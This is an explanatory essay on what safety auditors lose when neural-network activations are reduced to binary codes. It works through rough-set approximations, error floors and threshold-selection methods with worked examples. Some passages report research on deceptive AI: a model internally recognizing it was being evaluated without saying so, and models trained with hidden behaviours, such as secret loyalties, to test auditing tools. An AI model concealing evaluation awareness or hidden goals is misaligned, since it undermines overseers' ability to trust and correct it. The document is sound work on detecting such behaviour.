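# What auditors miss when a neural network's activations are reduced to binary symbols

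## What does an auditor see when a network's activity is turned into symbols?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. People who audit a network for safety often record only whether each neuron is on or off, rather than its exact value, and reason about the resulting pattern. This makes the network much easier to inspect, but it discards information, some of which may bear on whether the network is safe.

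*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a neuron as a single unit that takes in numbers from several other units and puts out one number. That number is the neuron's activation for a given input. In the small classifiers studied in *NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995), a neuron multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products, subtracts a constant c, and applies a fixed function f to the result, so its activation is a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − c). Many later networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as f, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, and afterwards only the activations change from one input to the next.

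Each layer of neurons computes its activations from those of the layer before. The list of activations at one layer for one input is that layer's representation of the input. In an informal note on reverse-engineering networks, Olah compares a neuron to a variable in a computer program and a layer's activations to the contents of the program's memory.

Suppose that a network sorts road scenes and that one of its neurons responds to wheels. Four images give this neuron activations of 0, 0.4, 1.2 and 8. An auditor picks a threshold, say 1, and writes the symbol 1 for any activation above it and 0 for the rest. The images receive 0, 0, 1 and 1. The activations 0.4 and 1.2 lie close together and get different symbols, while 1.2 and 8 lie far apart and get the same one. (Lu and colleagues also use the word "threshold" for the constant c, which is part of the network. Here it always means the auditor's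 cut.)

Discretization replaces continuous activations with a finite number of symbols, and binarization uses two. An auditor who binarizes every neuron in a layer gets a string such as 0110, called the input's code. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) did this in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* for a 40-neuron layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, using zero as the threshold. Forty neurons allow 2^40 codes, or about 1.1 trillion. Any description of a network in terms of codes is a symbolic abstraction, and an audit that bases its conclusions on binary codes, without going back to the activations, is a binarized audit.

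### Why auditors want symbols

The plainest reason to turn a network's activity into symbols is that people can read them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe that raw lists of activations are opaque to a human reader, and in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* they train a model to translate them into prose. Rules are an older kind of translation. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) gives a toy example: if a patient is over 60 and smokes, then the risk is high. A doctor can dispute or correct that rule, and an auditor can file it. Lu and colleagues noted in 1995 that a user can also turn an explicit rule into a database query and find every record that fits it.

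An auditor can also count the rules. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a systematic review, lists measures of comprehensibility based on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. It also lists a measure of completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. The counts matter because a long list of rules may be no easier to follow than the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that people's understanding drops sharply as the number of conditions grows, and Stan and colleagues caution that symbolic form alone does not make a description interpretable.

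Another advantage of binary symbols is that a computer can apply logic to them. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020), a method for extracting rules from image classifiers, merges "if A and B, then C" and "if A and not B, then C" into "if A, then C". Cheng and colleagues store their codes in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure for sets of 0/1 strings. Looking up a new code takes, at worst, time proportional to the number of neurons.

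Finally, symbols can give different models a common vocabulary. Neuron 12 in one model does not correspond to neuron 12 in another. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) therefore train one dictionary of 65,536 entries on several language models at once, then describe a new model in terms of those entries. Their audit reports list how strongly each model supports an entry instead of reducing that strength to a coarse label. Comparing models evidently requires shared entries but not on/off readings.

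Four products of this kind recur in the literature:

- A rulebook is a list of if–then statements that lead from codes to outputs.
- An automaton is a finite set of states with a transition for each possible input symbol; *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds one from a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, by taking the activations after each sequence as a state.
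- A set of allowed activation patterns holds the codes that appeared on correctly classified training data, sometimes with near neighbours added, and a monitor raises a warning when a new input produces a code outside the set.
- A list of active features names the learned features that respond most strongly to a piece of text.

A feature here is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. Researchers use features because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a classic vision model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that most current tools are based on learned features, directions in activation space or verbal descriptions, and few are based on neurons.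 Some researchers are now returning to neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a language model, and a second model used them to distinguish passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The choice between neurons and features makes little difference to thresholding, since a feature also has an activation that an auditor can divide into two ranges in the same way.

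### What an audit can be about

Black-box audits examine only a network's answers to the inputs someone has tried, while white-box audits examine its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that white-box monitoring has become more urgent because language models do more of their work without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an example of what worries Lindsey while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They saw internal signs that the model had recognized it was being evaluated, although its text did not mention this.

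An audit may also be about behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried yet, which safety decisions usually depend on. Cheng and colleagues contrast formal verification with their own monitor. Formal verification uses constraint solving to check every input within a bounded region, but in 2018 it worked only for small networks of a restricted kind. The monitor checks whether the code produced by each new input resembles one from training, so it does not predict behaviour before an input arrives.

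An auditor who can see a network's internal state may still not learn how it behaves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then had an AI agent try to identify each model's behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used only prompts and outputs. Lists of the 50 most active features at each position in a text helped little. These results depend on the tool and on how the models acquired their behaviours. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that individual neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

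### Fidelity, and fidelity to what

The usual test of a symbolic abstraction is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares an output with the right answer. If a network is right on 90 of 100 inputs and a rulebook agrees with it on 95, the rulebook's fidelity is 95%, but its accuracy may be between 85% and 95%, depending on which five inputs they disagree on. Researchers normally measure fidelity on held-out inputs, which were not used to build the rules. *J-Miner* (2026), which derives rulebooks from language-model classifiers, reports at least 90% fidelity on three of six tasks with only 16 features. Fidelity measures only whether outputs match on inputs like those tested, so a rulebook with high fidelity can still be wrong about how the network reaches its outputs.

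Rule extraction dates from the late 1980s. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) traces it to Gallant's expert systems, in which on/off units encoded "and" statements, and to the work of Towell and Shavlik, who refined hand-written rules by training a network on them and then extracted the revised rules. *NeuroRule* (1995) pruned a trained network and grouped the remaining neurons' activations into clusters before writing rules. A definition quoted in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) calls for a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. In their survey of earlier work, Townsend and colleagues note that researchers often observe a trade-off between these two aims, explainability and fidelity, which they attribute to the information lost when continuous values become discrete.

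Fidelity nearly always refers to the task label, the category that developers trained the network to predict. The auditor cares about a safety label, such as safe or unsafe behaviour, and an error in the task label may or may not affect safety. One of the networks that Cheng and colleagues monitored picks out the vehicle directly ahead on a motorway, or reports that there is none, and that choice is its task label. Choosing the wrong one of two cars at the same distance may do no harm, but reporting an empty lane behind a stationary lorry could kill someone. A fidelity score counts each error as one mismatch.

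Rare behaviour makes this worse. Some of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in particular contexts. If one surfaces in 1 conversation out of 100, a rulebook that omits it can still reach 99% fidelity, but it will be wrong in exactly the conversations the audit was meant to find.

### Describing with bits and computing with bits

Binarization normally changes the auditor's description of the network, not the network itself. The wheel neuron with an activation of 1.2 still passes 1.2 to the next layer, whichever symbol the auditor records.

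A network computes with bits when its neurons output only 0 or 1. A layer's code then contains everything that later layers receive from it, so two inputs with the same code must produce the same output unless another path bypasses the layer. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* seeks a related exactness with a logic that allows degrees of truth. If all the neurons meet a stated condition, the extracted formula represents the network exactly. In *ERIC*, the logic program computes with bits from a chosen layer onward, but the image classifier it imitates does not.

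Every network on a digital computer already computes with bits, since the machine stores each activation in a finite number of them. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) states that a recurrent network with D neurons and k bits per activation is equivalent to an automaton with 2^(kD) states. For ten neurons at 16 bits each, this exact symbolic description has 2^160 states, roughly 10^48, which is far too many for anyone to read. Keeping one bit per neuron gives a readable version with 1,024 codes, but each code stands for 2^150 different states on average.

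### True of the code, false of the input

Different activations can thus share the same code. *Modeling Behavioral Patterns in News Recommendations Using Fuzzy Neural Networks* (2026) gives a simple example. Its model ranks news articles by a graded score, but the rules extracted from it return only true or false. Articles with the same answer tie, so their order within each group is lost. At thresholds above 0.8, the rules give every article the same answer.

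This loss of information can lead a safety auditor from a correct observation to a false conclusion. Suppose the road-scene network outputs "car" when the wheel neuron's activation exceeds 5, and "bicycle" otherwise. An auditor tests images with activations of 0, 0.4, 7 and 8. Every image with the symbol 1 produces "car", so the auditor concludes that 1 always goes with "car". But an image with an activation of 1.2 also gets the symbol 1, and the network outputs "bicycle" for it. The auditor cannot find this mistake from the symbols alone, because 1.2 and 8 are both recorded as 1.

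Auditors who have labelled inputs can at least count such failures. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) counts an input as a false positive if it satisfies a rule's condition but lacks the feature the rule is supposed to detect, and as a false negative if it has the feature but does not satisfy the condition. These failures can be common. The rates that Cheng and colleagues report for their digit classifier imply that about three in ten of its mistakes came with a code already in the allowed set, even when the monitor required an exact match.

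A different summary would lose different information. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes monitors that store the lowest and highest activation of each neuron over the training data. If the "car" images had activations of 7 and 8, a monitor with a separate range for that category would flag an activation of 1.2 if the network called the input a car. But ranges, unlike on/off codes, do not record which neurons were active together. Making the summary ever finer would not solve the problem, because a monitor that distinguished every input would treat every new one as unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues want an abstraction that is "abstract enough, but not too abstract". How much an auditor can conclude from a code depends on which inputs share it, known as its indiscernibility class, and on whether those inputs also share a safety label.

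## When do two different behaviours look the same to the auditor?

Two behaviours look the same to an auditor when the inputs that produce them share a code. Rough-set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak proposed in 1982, is a branch of mathematics for working out what someone can still conclude from data when several objects may have the same description, such as patients with identical symptoms.

Rough set analysis starts from an information table, with one row for each object and one column for each attribute (Pawlak and Skowron, *Rudiments of rough sets*, 2007). In an audit, the rows are inputs, and the columns hold the auditor's readings of neurons or features. A further column, the decision, holds the label the auditor wants to work out from the others.

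Let U be the set of inputs in the table and B a set of columns. Two inputs x and y are indiscernible with respect to B if c(x) = c(y) for every column c in B. This relation divides U into classes that do not overlap, and B(x) is the class that contains x. When B holds the auditor's binary readings, each class contains all the inputs that share a code. Pawlak and Skowron compare the definition with Leibniz's principle that things are indiscernible if they agree in every available respect, though rough-set theory requires agreement only on the chosen columns.

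If the columns held exact activations, almost every input would form its own class. Users of rough set theory therefore discretize continuous data before forming classes. In *Bayesian Approach to Neuro-Rough Models for Modelling HIV*, Marwala and Crossingham (2007) divided demographic data on pregnant women in South Africa into four partitions, a number they chose to balance accuracy against computing time. Their rough-set model predicted HIV status with 58% accuracy, compared with 62% for a neural network, although the two models differ in more than discretization.

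### Ten inputs and two neurons

Suppose an auditor has ten inputs to a network and reads two of its neurons, a and b. The network behaves unsafely on x10 and safely on the other nine. The auditor first sets both thresholds at 0.5, then raises the threshold for a to 0.8.

| Input | a | b | Behaviour | Code with a's threshold at 0.5 | Code with a's threshold at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | safe | 00 | 00 |
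| x2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | safe | 00 | 00 |
| x3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | safe | 01 | 01 |
| x4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | safe | 01 | 01 |
| x5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | safe | 10 | 00 |
| x6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | safe | 10 | 00 |
| x7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | safe | 11 | 01 |
| x8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | safe | 11 | 01 |
| x9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | safe | 11 | 01 |
| x10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | unsafe | 11 | 11 |

With both thresholds at 0.5, the inputs fall into four classes: {x1, x2}, {x3, x4}, {x5, x6} and {x7, x8, x9, x10}. The unsafe input has the highest activation on both neurons, but it has the same code as three harmless inputs.

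Now let X be the set of inputs with some property, such as unsafe behaviour. Its lower approximation contains every input whose whole class has the property, and its upper approximation contains every input whose class has at least one member with it:

- lower approximation of X = {x in U : B(x) ⊆ X}
- upper approximation of X = {x in U : B(x) ∩ X ≠ ∅}

The boundary region is the upper approximation minus the lower one. In the example, no class consists entirely of unsafe inputs, so the unsafe set has an empty lower approximation. Its upper approximation is {x7, x8, x9, x10}, the class that contains x10, so its boundary region is the same four inputs.

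The safe set has a lower approximation of six inputs, x1 to x6, and an upper approximation of all ten. The safe and unsafe sets are complements, so an input is certainly safe exactly when it lies outside the upper approximation of the unsafe set. An auditor with these codes can confirm that six inputs are safe but cannot confirm that any input is unsafe. Pawlak and Skowron call a set like the unsafe one internally indefinable.

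The network's behaviour on each of x7 to x10 is clear-cut. The boundary exists only because the codes are coarse, and a different choice of columns or thresholds could remove it. Pawlak and Skowron borrow Dubois and Prade's comparison with an image, in which rough-set theory concerns the size of the pixels, while fuzzy-set theory, which allows partial membership in a set, concerns the shades of grey.

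### Measuring what stays open

The accuracy of approximation is one measure of how well a set of codes captures a label. Pawlak (1984) defines it in *Rough classification* as the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper one. It is 0/4 = 0 for the unsafe set and 6/10 = 0.6 for the safe set.

The quality of approximation is the share of inputs that fall in classes with only one label. It equals the total size of the lower approximations of all the labels divided by the number of inputs, which here is (0 + 6)/10, or 60%. Quality is 100% only if every code determines the label.

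Rough membership applies to individual inputs. It is the fraction of an input's class that has the property:

μ(x) = |B(x) ∩ X| / |B(x)|

The rough membership value for unsafe behaviour is 1/4 for each of x7 to x10 and 0 for the rest. The 1/4 can be read as the conditional probability that an input picked at random from the ten is unsafe, given only that its code is 11. The value is the same for x10 as for the harmless x7 because it depends only on the code. Pawlak and Skowron, who proposed the measure in *Rough membership functions* (1993), point out that it is computed from the observable information about objects and not from the objects themselves.

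Pawlak tried the method on records of 150 heart patients from a Warsaw hospital. Experts had sorted the patients into six groups by state of health, and each record had seven attributes with three to five possible values each. The first group had ten patients. Only four of them had a description that no patient outside the group shared, while the other six had the same descriptions as five patients from other groups. The group's accuracy was therefore 4/15, or 0.27. Two other groups, of 15 and 4 patients, had an accuracy of 1. Across all six groups, 125 of the 150 patients had a description that no patient outside their own group shared, a quality of 83%. (Pawlak gives 0.87, which does not follow from the counts in the article.) In the first group, however, the records were enough to identify the state of health of only 40% of the patients.

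The result also depends on how finely the labels divide the cases. When Pawlak combined the first two groups into one, 54 of its 56 patients were in its lower approximation, compared with 4 + 33 = 37 when the groups were separate. The records of the 17 additional patients were enough to place them in one of the two groups, but not to determine which. Similarly, if a class contains one input that makes a network lie and another that makes it leak a password, an auditor can tell from the code that something is wrong, but not which behaviour it is.

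High quality is easier to reach when many classes have only one member, because a class of one cannot contain two different labels. In Pawlak's data, 104 of the 125 distinct descriptions belonged to a single patient. All these measures describe the inputs in the table, and applying them to new inputs requires further assumptions.

### The fewest errors a rulebook can make

A rulebook that works from codes gives the same output for every input in a class. If the class contains more than one label, some of those outputs must be wrong. Suppose that class i has nᵢ members and that its most common label covers mᵢ of them. Whatever output the rulebook gives, it is wrong on at least nᵢ − mᵢ members. Over a table of N inputs, the error rate therefore cannot be lower than

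error floor = Σᵢ (nᵢ − mᵢ) / N

A majority rulebook, which gives each code the most common label in its class, reaches this floor exactly. A decision tree or a second neural network that receives only the codes cannot do better, because it also has to give one output per code. Choosing outputs at random does not help either, because the expected number of errors is then an average over fixed choices, none of which makes fewer errors than the majority rulebook.

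In the ten-input example, only the class with code 11 mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. It contains one unsafe input, so the floor is 1/10. The majority rulebook outputs "safe" for every code. Its fidelity to the network is 90%, the highest possible for any rulebook on these codes, but it misses the only unsafe input.

An auditor could instead make the rulebook output "unsafe" for code 11. The rulebook would then catch x10 but raise false alarms on x7, x8 and x9, and its fidelity would fall to 70%. Which version is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Pawlak and Skowron's survey describes another option, the generalized decision, which assigns each code the set of all labels found in its class. Code 11 then gets {safe, unsafe}. For every input in the table, the assigned set includes the correct label, and the auditor can see which four inputs need to be checked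 against the activations.

The quality of approximation excludes every member of a mixed class, while the error floor counts only the minority. With two labels, the minority is at most half of any mixed class, so the floor is at most half of 1 minus the quality. If the quality is 60%, for example, the floor is at most 20%. But a low floor does not guarantee high quality. If every class had 99 safe members and one unsafe member, the floor would be 1% and the quality would be zero. A rulebook could then match the network 99% of the time, but an auditor could not establish from any code that an input was safe.

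### Information that no later step can restore

Information theory gives a more general version of this limit. Let Y be the network's behaviour on a randomly chosen input, A the activations and C the code. The mutual information I(Y; C) is the amount, in bits, by which learning the code reduces uncertainty about the behaviour. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that

I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; A)

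whenever C is computed from A alone. Codes thus never carry more information about behaviour than the activations do.

The proof is short. One can split the information that A and C jointly provide about Y in two ways:

I(Y; A, C) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; C | A) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; A | C)

The term I(Y; C | A) is the information the code adds about behaviour when the activations are already known. It is zero because the activations determine the code, so I(Y; A) − I(Y; C) = I(Y; A | C), which is never negative. This difference is the loss from discretization, and it measures how much the activations still reveal about behaviour among inputs with the same code.

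If one of the ten inputs is chosen at random, the uncertainty about whether it is safe is 0.469 bits. The activations remove all of it because no two inputs have the same pair of values. With both thresholds at 0.5, knowing that an input has code 11 still leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Four of the ten inputs have that code, and the other codes leave no uncertainty, so an average of 0.4 × 0.811 = 0.325 bits remains. The codes remove 0.144 bits, less than a third of what the activations remove.

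The inequality also applies to anything an auditor later builds from the codes, whether a rulebook, an automaton or a set of allowed patterns. The auditor needs another source, such as the activations or the input, to recover what is missing. Nothing is lost if the network itself computes with bits, or if the behaviour depends on the activations only through the code.

The theorem limits what codes contain, which is different from what an auditor learns from them. Many rules based on exact activations would separate x10 from the other nine inputs, but most would probably fail on new inputs. With few examples, an auditor may well predict better from codes, even though the activations contain more information.

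### Adding a threshold and moving one

Suppose the auditor keeps the threshold of 0.5 on neuron a and adds a second one at 0.8. The neuron now has three symbols, for low, middle and high activations. Two inputs with the same new code lie on the same side of every threshold, so they also had the same code before. Adding a threshold can therefore split classes but never merge them.

In the example, the added threshold splits {x7, x8, x9, x10} into {x7, x8, x9} and {x10} and leaves the other classes unchanged. Quality rises to 100% and the error floor falls to zero. Splitting a class cannot lower quality, because a class with one label still has one label after it is split. It cannot raise the error floor either, because a rulebook can give each piece the output it gave the whole class. *Foundations of Rough Set Theory* (Banerjee, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) states that as the classes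 become finer, lower approximations can only grow and upper ones can only shrink, so the boundary can only get thinner.

Adding a threshold may still not capture the distinction that matters. For example, a threshold at 0.65 on neuron a would separate x7 and x9 from x8 and x10, raising quality from 60% to 80%. But x10 would still share its code with a harmless input, and the best rulebook would still have a 10% error rate.

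Adding a neuron to the code has the same effect as adding a threshold, and leaving one out has the opposite effect. When Pawlak removed any one of the seven attributes from the heart data, the number of distinct descriptions fell from 125 to between 100 and 118. Without the sixth attribute, the accuracy for the smallest group, of four patients, dropped from 1 to 0. (A reduct is a smallest set of attributes that avoids such losses.)

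Moving a threshold amounts to adding the new one, which splits classes, and then removing the old one, which merges them. If the auditor moves neuron a's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, only the inputs with activations between those values, x5 to x9, change their symbol. Inputs x7, x8 and x9 separate from x10 and join x3 and x4, while x5 and x6 join x1 and x2. Every input in the two merged classes is safe, so the move loses no information about the safety label, and quality is again 100%.

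The merges can matter a lot for another label. Suppose the network's task is to tell cars from bicycles, and it outputs "car" for x5 to x10 and "bicycle" for x1 to x4. With a's threshold at 0.5, every class has a single task label. With the threshold at 0.8, both merged classes contain cars and bicycles, and only x10 is in a class with one task label.

| Thresholds on neuron a | Classes | Quality, safety label | Best fidelity, safety label | Quality, task label | Best fidelity, task label |
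|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 60% |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An auditor who chose between 0.5 and 0.8 by task fidelity would choose 0.5, the threshold that hides the unsafe input. Using both thresholds avoids this choice, but a second threshold on every neuron of a 40-neuron layer would raise the number of possible codes from 2^40 to 3^40, about 12 million trillion, and make the description harder to read.

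### How a high average hides a rare case

Fidelity is an average that we can break down by class or by behaviour. The majority rulebook in the example agrees with the network on all six inputs in the unmixed classes and on three of the four inputs with code 11, so the breakdown by class is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 75% = 90%. The rulebook is right on every safe input and wrong on every unsafe one, so the breakdown by behaviour is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. Only the second breakdown shows that the rulebook is useless for finding unsafe behaviour. The rarer a behaviour is, the less fidelity a rulebook loses by missing it, as with the hidden behaviour that appears in 1 conversation out of 100.

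Adding easy inputs can raise the averages while leaving x10 just as well hidden. Suppose that the auditor adds 90 safe inputs, all with code 00, and keeps the same network and thresholds. The majority rulebook's fidelity rises from 90% to 99%, and the quality of approximation, which is also an average over the table, rises from 60% to 96%. The figures for the unsafe set do not change. Its lower approximation is still empty, its upper approximation still has four members, and its accuracy is still zero. An auditor looking for a rare behaviour should therefore calculate these figures for that behaviour separately.

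Choosing between rulebooks by fidelity can favour the worse one. If ten of 10,000 inputs are unsafe, a rulebook that always outputs "safe" has a fidelity of 99.9%. Another that catches all ten unsafe inputs but raises 20 false alarms has a fidelity of 99.8%, so it ranks lower, although most safety auditors would surely prefer it.

Separate figures help only if the table contains the rare case. Without x10, the class with code 11 would have three members, all safe. Even with both thresholds at 0.5, quality would be 100% and the error floor would be zero. The auditor would then record code 11 as safe, although a later input like x10 would have the same code.

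## How are thresholds chosen, and which differences does each choice erase?

Raising neuron a's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 separated the unsafe input x10 from its harmless neighbours but also merged inputs with different task labels. An auditor with thousands of neurons cannot try thresholds one at a time, so they need a rule for setting them. Unsupervised rules use only the activations, while supervised rules also use a label.

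### A threshold at zero

The simplest threshold for ReLU neurons is zero, which Cheng and colleagues used for their digit classifier. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 when its weighted sum is negative, so the symbol 0 records exactly what later layers receive from it. The symbol 1 merges all positive activations, from barely above zero to the largest.

If an auditor records these symbols for every neuron in a ReLU network, the full on-off pattern fixes a linear function. A neuron that is on passes its weighted sum along unchanged, and a neuron that is off passes along zero. With one layer of neurons between input and output, the output is therefore

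y = W₂D(W₁x + c₁) + c₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ hold the weights, c₁ and c₂ are constants, and D multiplies each neuron's sum by 1 if the neuron is on and by 0 if it is off. Inputs with the same pattern have the same D, so the network applies the same weights and constants to all of them. The argument repeats layer by layer in deeper networks.

A linear function still gives different outputs for different inputs. The wheel neuron from the road-scene network is on at both 1.2 and 8, but the network outputs "bicycle" for one and "car" for the other. An auditor can tell from the pattern which formula the network applies, but can't tell which answer it gives.

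For some networks, the on-off pattern is not enough to determine the formula. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) studies two digit classifiers, one with a max-pooling layer and one without. Max-pooling passes on only the largest of several activations. A different activation can become the largest while all of them stay positive, which changes the formula but not the code.

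A threshold at zero may also fail to distinguish any inputs. Every activation in the ten-input table lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so all ten inputs would receive the code 11.

### Thresholds from the spread of activations

Berthier and colleagues tried three unsupervised rules. They reduced each layer to a few features, computed from the neurons' weighted sums before ReLU, and then divided each feature's range into intervals.

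Equal-width binning divides the range between the lowest and highest values in the training data into k equal parts. In the ten-input table, both neurons range from 0.1 to 0.9, so two bins give a threshold of 0.5 on each. Only the two extreme values affect where the threshold falls. If x10 had an activation of 9 on neuron a instead of 0.9, the threshold would move to 4.55, and only x10 would be above it. If a harmless input had the activation of 9 instead, x10 would be below the threshold with the rest of the inputs.

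Quantile binning instead gives every bin about the same number of training inputs. With two bins, the threshold is the median, which is 0.6 for neuron a and 0.65 for neuron b. An activation exactly at the threshold gets the symbol 0. Input x10 then shares its code only with x8. A single extreme value barely moves these thresholds, but no bin can isolate a rare behaviour. With four bins, each holds about 250 of every 1,000 inputs, so a one-in-a-thousand input shares its bin with about 249 others, and only a combination of several neurons could distinguish it.

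Berthier and colleagues add an open-ended interval at each end of the range, for values lower or higher than any in the training data. They assume such values are corner cases for the network. A plain on-off code has no separate symbol for them, so an activation of 50 on neuron a would look the same as one of 0.9.

Their third rule places thresholds at gaps in the training values. It estimates the density of the values by centering a small bell curve on each one and adding the curves. It then sets thresholds where this density crosses a chosen lower bound and at prominent dips above that bound. For neuron a, bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05 produce dips near 0.48 and 0.81, and thresholds there isolate x10 without using any labels. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the curves blur into a single hump with no dips.

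Even with well-chosen smoothing, this rule gives the same symbol to all activations under the same hump. It therefore separates unsafe inputs only if their activations lie apart from the rest. An unsafe input at 0.65 on neuron a would get the same symbol as the harmless ones at 0.6 and 0.7.

### Clustering with a check on accuracy

None of these rules tests whether the merged differences matter to the network. Lu and colleagues built such a test into *NeuroRule* in 1995. For each neuron, their program goes through the training inputs in order and adds each activation to the nearest cluster if it is within a distance ε. Otherwise the activation starts a new cluster. The program then replaces each activation with its cluster's average and runs the rest of the network on these averages. If accuracy falls below a required level, it reduces ε and starts again.

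In Lu and colleagues' worked example, pruning had left a network with 3 hidden neurons and 17 of its 386 original connections. With ε = 0.6, the three neurons' activations were grouped into 3, 2 and 3 clusters, so there were 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible codes. Lu and colleagues could list the network's output for each code and derive the rules from those outputs.

The accuracy check is an average over the task label, so it can miss a rare behaviour, as a fidelity score can. The clusters also depend on the order of the inputs. With ε = 0.25 and the ten inputs in their usual order, x5 and x7 both have an activation of 0.6 on neuron a, but they end up in different clusters because the program places x5 before x6 starts a new cluster at 0.7.

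### Entropy and the cost of a threshold

Supervised rules put thresholds where the labels change. The best-known one comes from Fayyad and Irani (1993) and uses entropy, which measures how mixed the labels in a set S are:

Ent(S) = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of inputs with label j. Entropy is 0 bits if all the inputs have the same label and 1 bit if two labels are equally common. A threshold splits the N inputs in S into S₁ and S₂, and its gain is the average drop in entropy:

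Gain = Ent(S) − (|S₁|/N) Ent(S₁) − (|S₂|/N) Ent(S₂)

The method picks the threshold with the highest gain and then repeats the search on each side of it. It can skip many candidates because, as *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* notes, Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the best threshold never lies between two neighbouring values whose inputs all have the same label.

The search also needs a stopping rule, because more thresholds can always make the intervals purer until each contains only one label or one value. Fayyad and Irani took theirs from the minimum-description-length (MDL) principle, which prefers whichever description of the data takes the fewest bits, including the bits needed to state the description itself. A threshold saves N × Gain bits when someone lists the labels. It costs log₂(N − 1) bits to specify which of the N − 1 gaps between inputs it occupies, plus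 Δ bits to describe the labels on each side. The method accepts the threshold only if the saving exceeds the cost:

Gain > [log₂(N − 1) + Δ] / N

Δ = log₂(3ᵏ − 2) − [k Ent(S) − k₁ Ent(S₁) − k₂ Ent(S₂)]

where k, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of different labels in S, S₁ and S₂.

Suppose the network in the ten-input example has a new task, in which the label is 1 when b exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Six inputs have the label 1 and four have the label 0, so the entropy is 0.971 bits. A threshold of 0.5 on neuron b leaves only one label on each side, so its gain is also 0.971. The correction Δ is log₂ 7 − 2 × 0.971 = 0.865. The required gain is therefore (3.170 + 0.865)/10 = 0.404, and the threshold passes easily. The table gives the best threshold for each combination of label and neuron.

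| Label | Neuron | Best threshold | Gain | Required gain | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | b | 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.404 | yes |
| Task | a | 0.25 | 0.322 | 0.566 | no |
| Safety | a | 0.8 | 0.469 | 0.504 | no |
| Safety | b | 0.85 | 0.469 | 0.504 | no |
| Safety, with every row doubled | a | 0.8 | 0.469 | 0.306 | yes |

An auditor who discretizes by the task label therefore gets one threshold on b and none on a. The resulting codes predict the task label perfectly, but x10 now has the same code as five safe inputs, up from three when both neurons had a threshold of 0.5.

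### One unsafe case is too little evidence

Using the safety label to choose thresholds does not help here. A threshold of 0.8 on neuron a separates x10 from the other nine inputs, and so does a threshold of 0.85 on neuron b. Each would save 4.69 bits but add 5.04, so the method rejects both. Neither neuron then has a threshold, so all ten inputs look alike.

Adding safe inputs would not change this. Under the formula, a single unsafe input in a table of seven or more inputs never justifies a threshold, however cleanly a neuron separates it. Two unsafe inputs do justify one, even in a very large table, if their activations both fall on the same side of all the safe ones. Doubling every row of the ten-input table has the same effect, but copied rows add no evidence. The two unsafe inputs would have to be separate observations.

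The separation also has to be fairly clean. Suppose 2 of 1,000 inputs are unsafe, and a threshold would put both in an interval with 20 safe inputs. That threshold would help an auditor by reducing the number of inputs to check from 1,000 to 22. But it would save only 11.1 bits and add 13.6, so the method rejects it.

Kerber (1992), in *ChiMerge*, uses a different test that would keep the threshold for x10. ChiMerge starts with a separate interval for every distinct value and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring intervals whose label mixes are most alike. It measures the difference between them with the chi-squared statistic,

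χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

where the sum runs over both intervals and all labels, and the expected counts are those that would occur if both intervals had the same mix of labels. Merging stops when every remaining pair differs by more than a chosen amount. With two labels, a common choice is 3.84, which corresponds to a 5% significance level.

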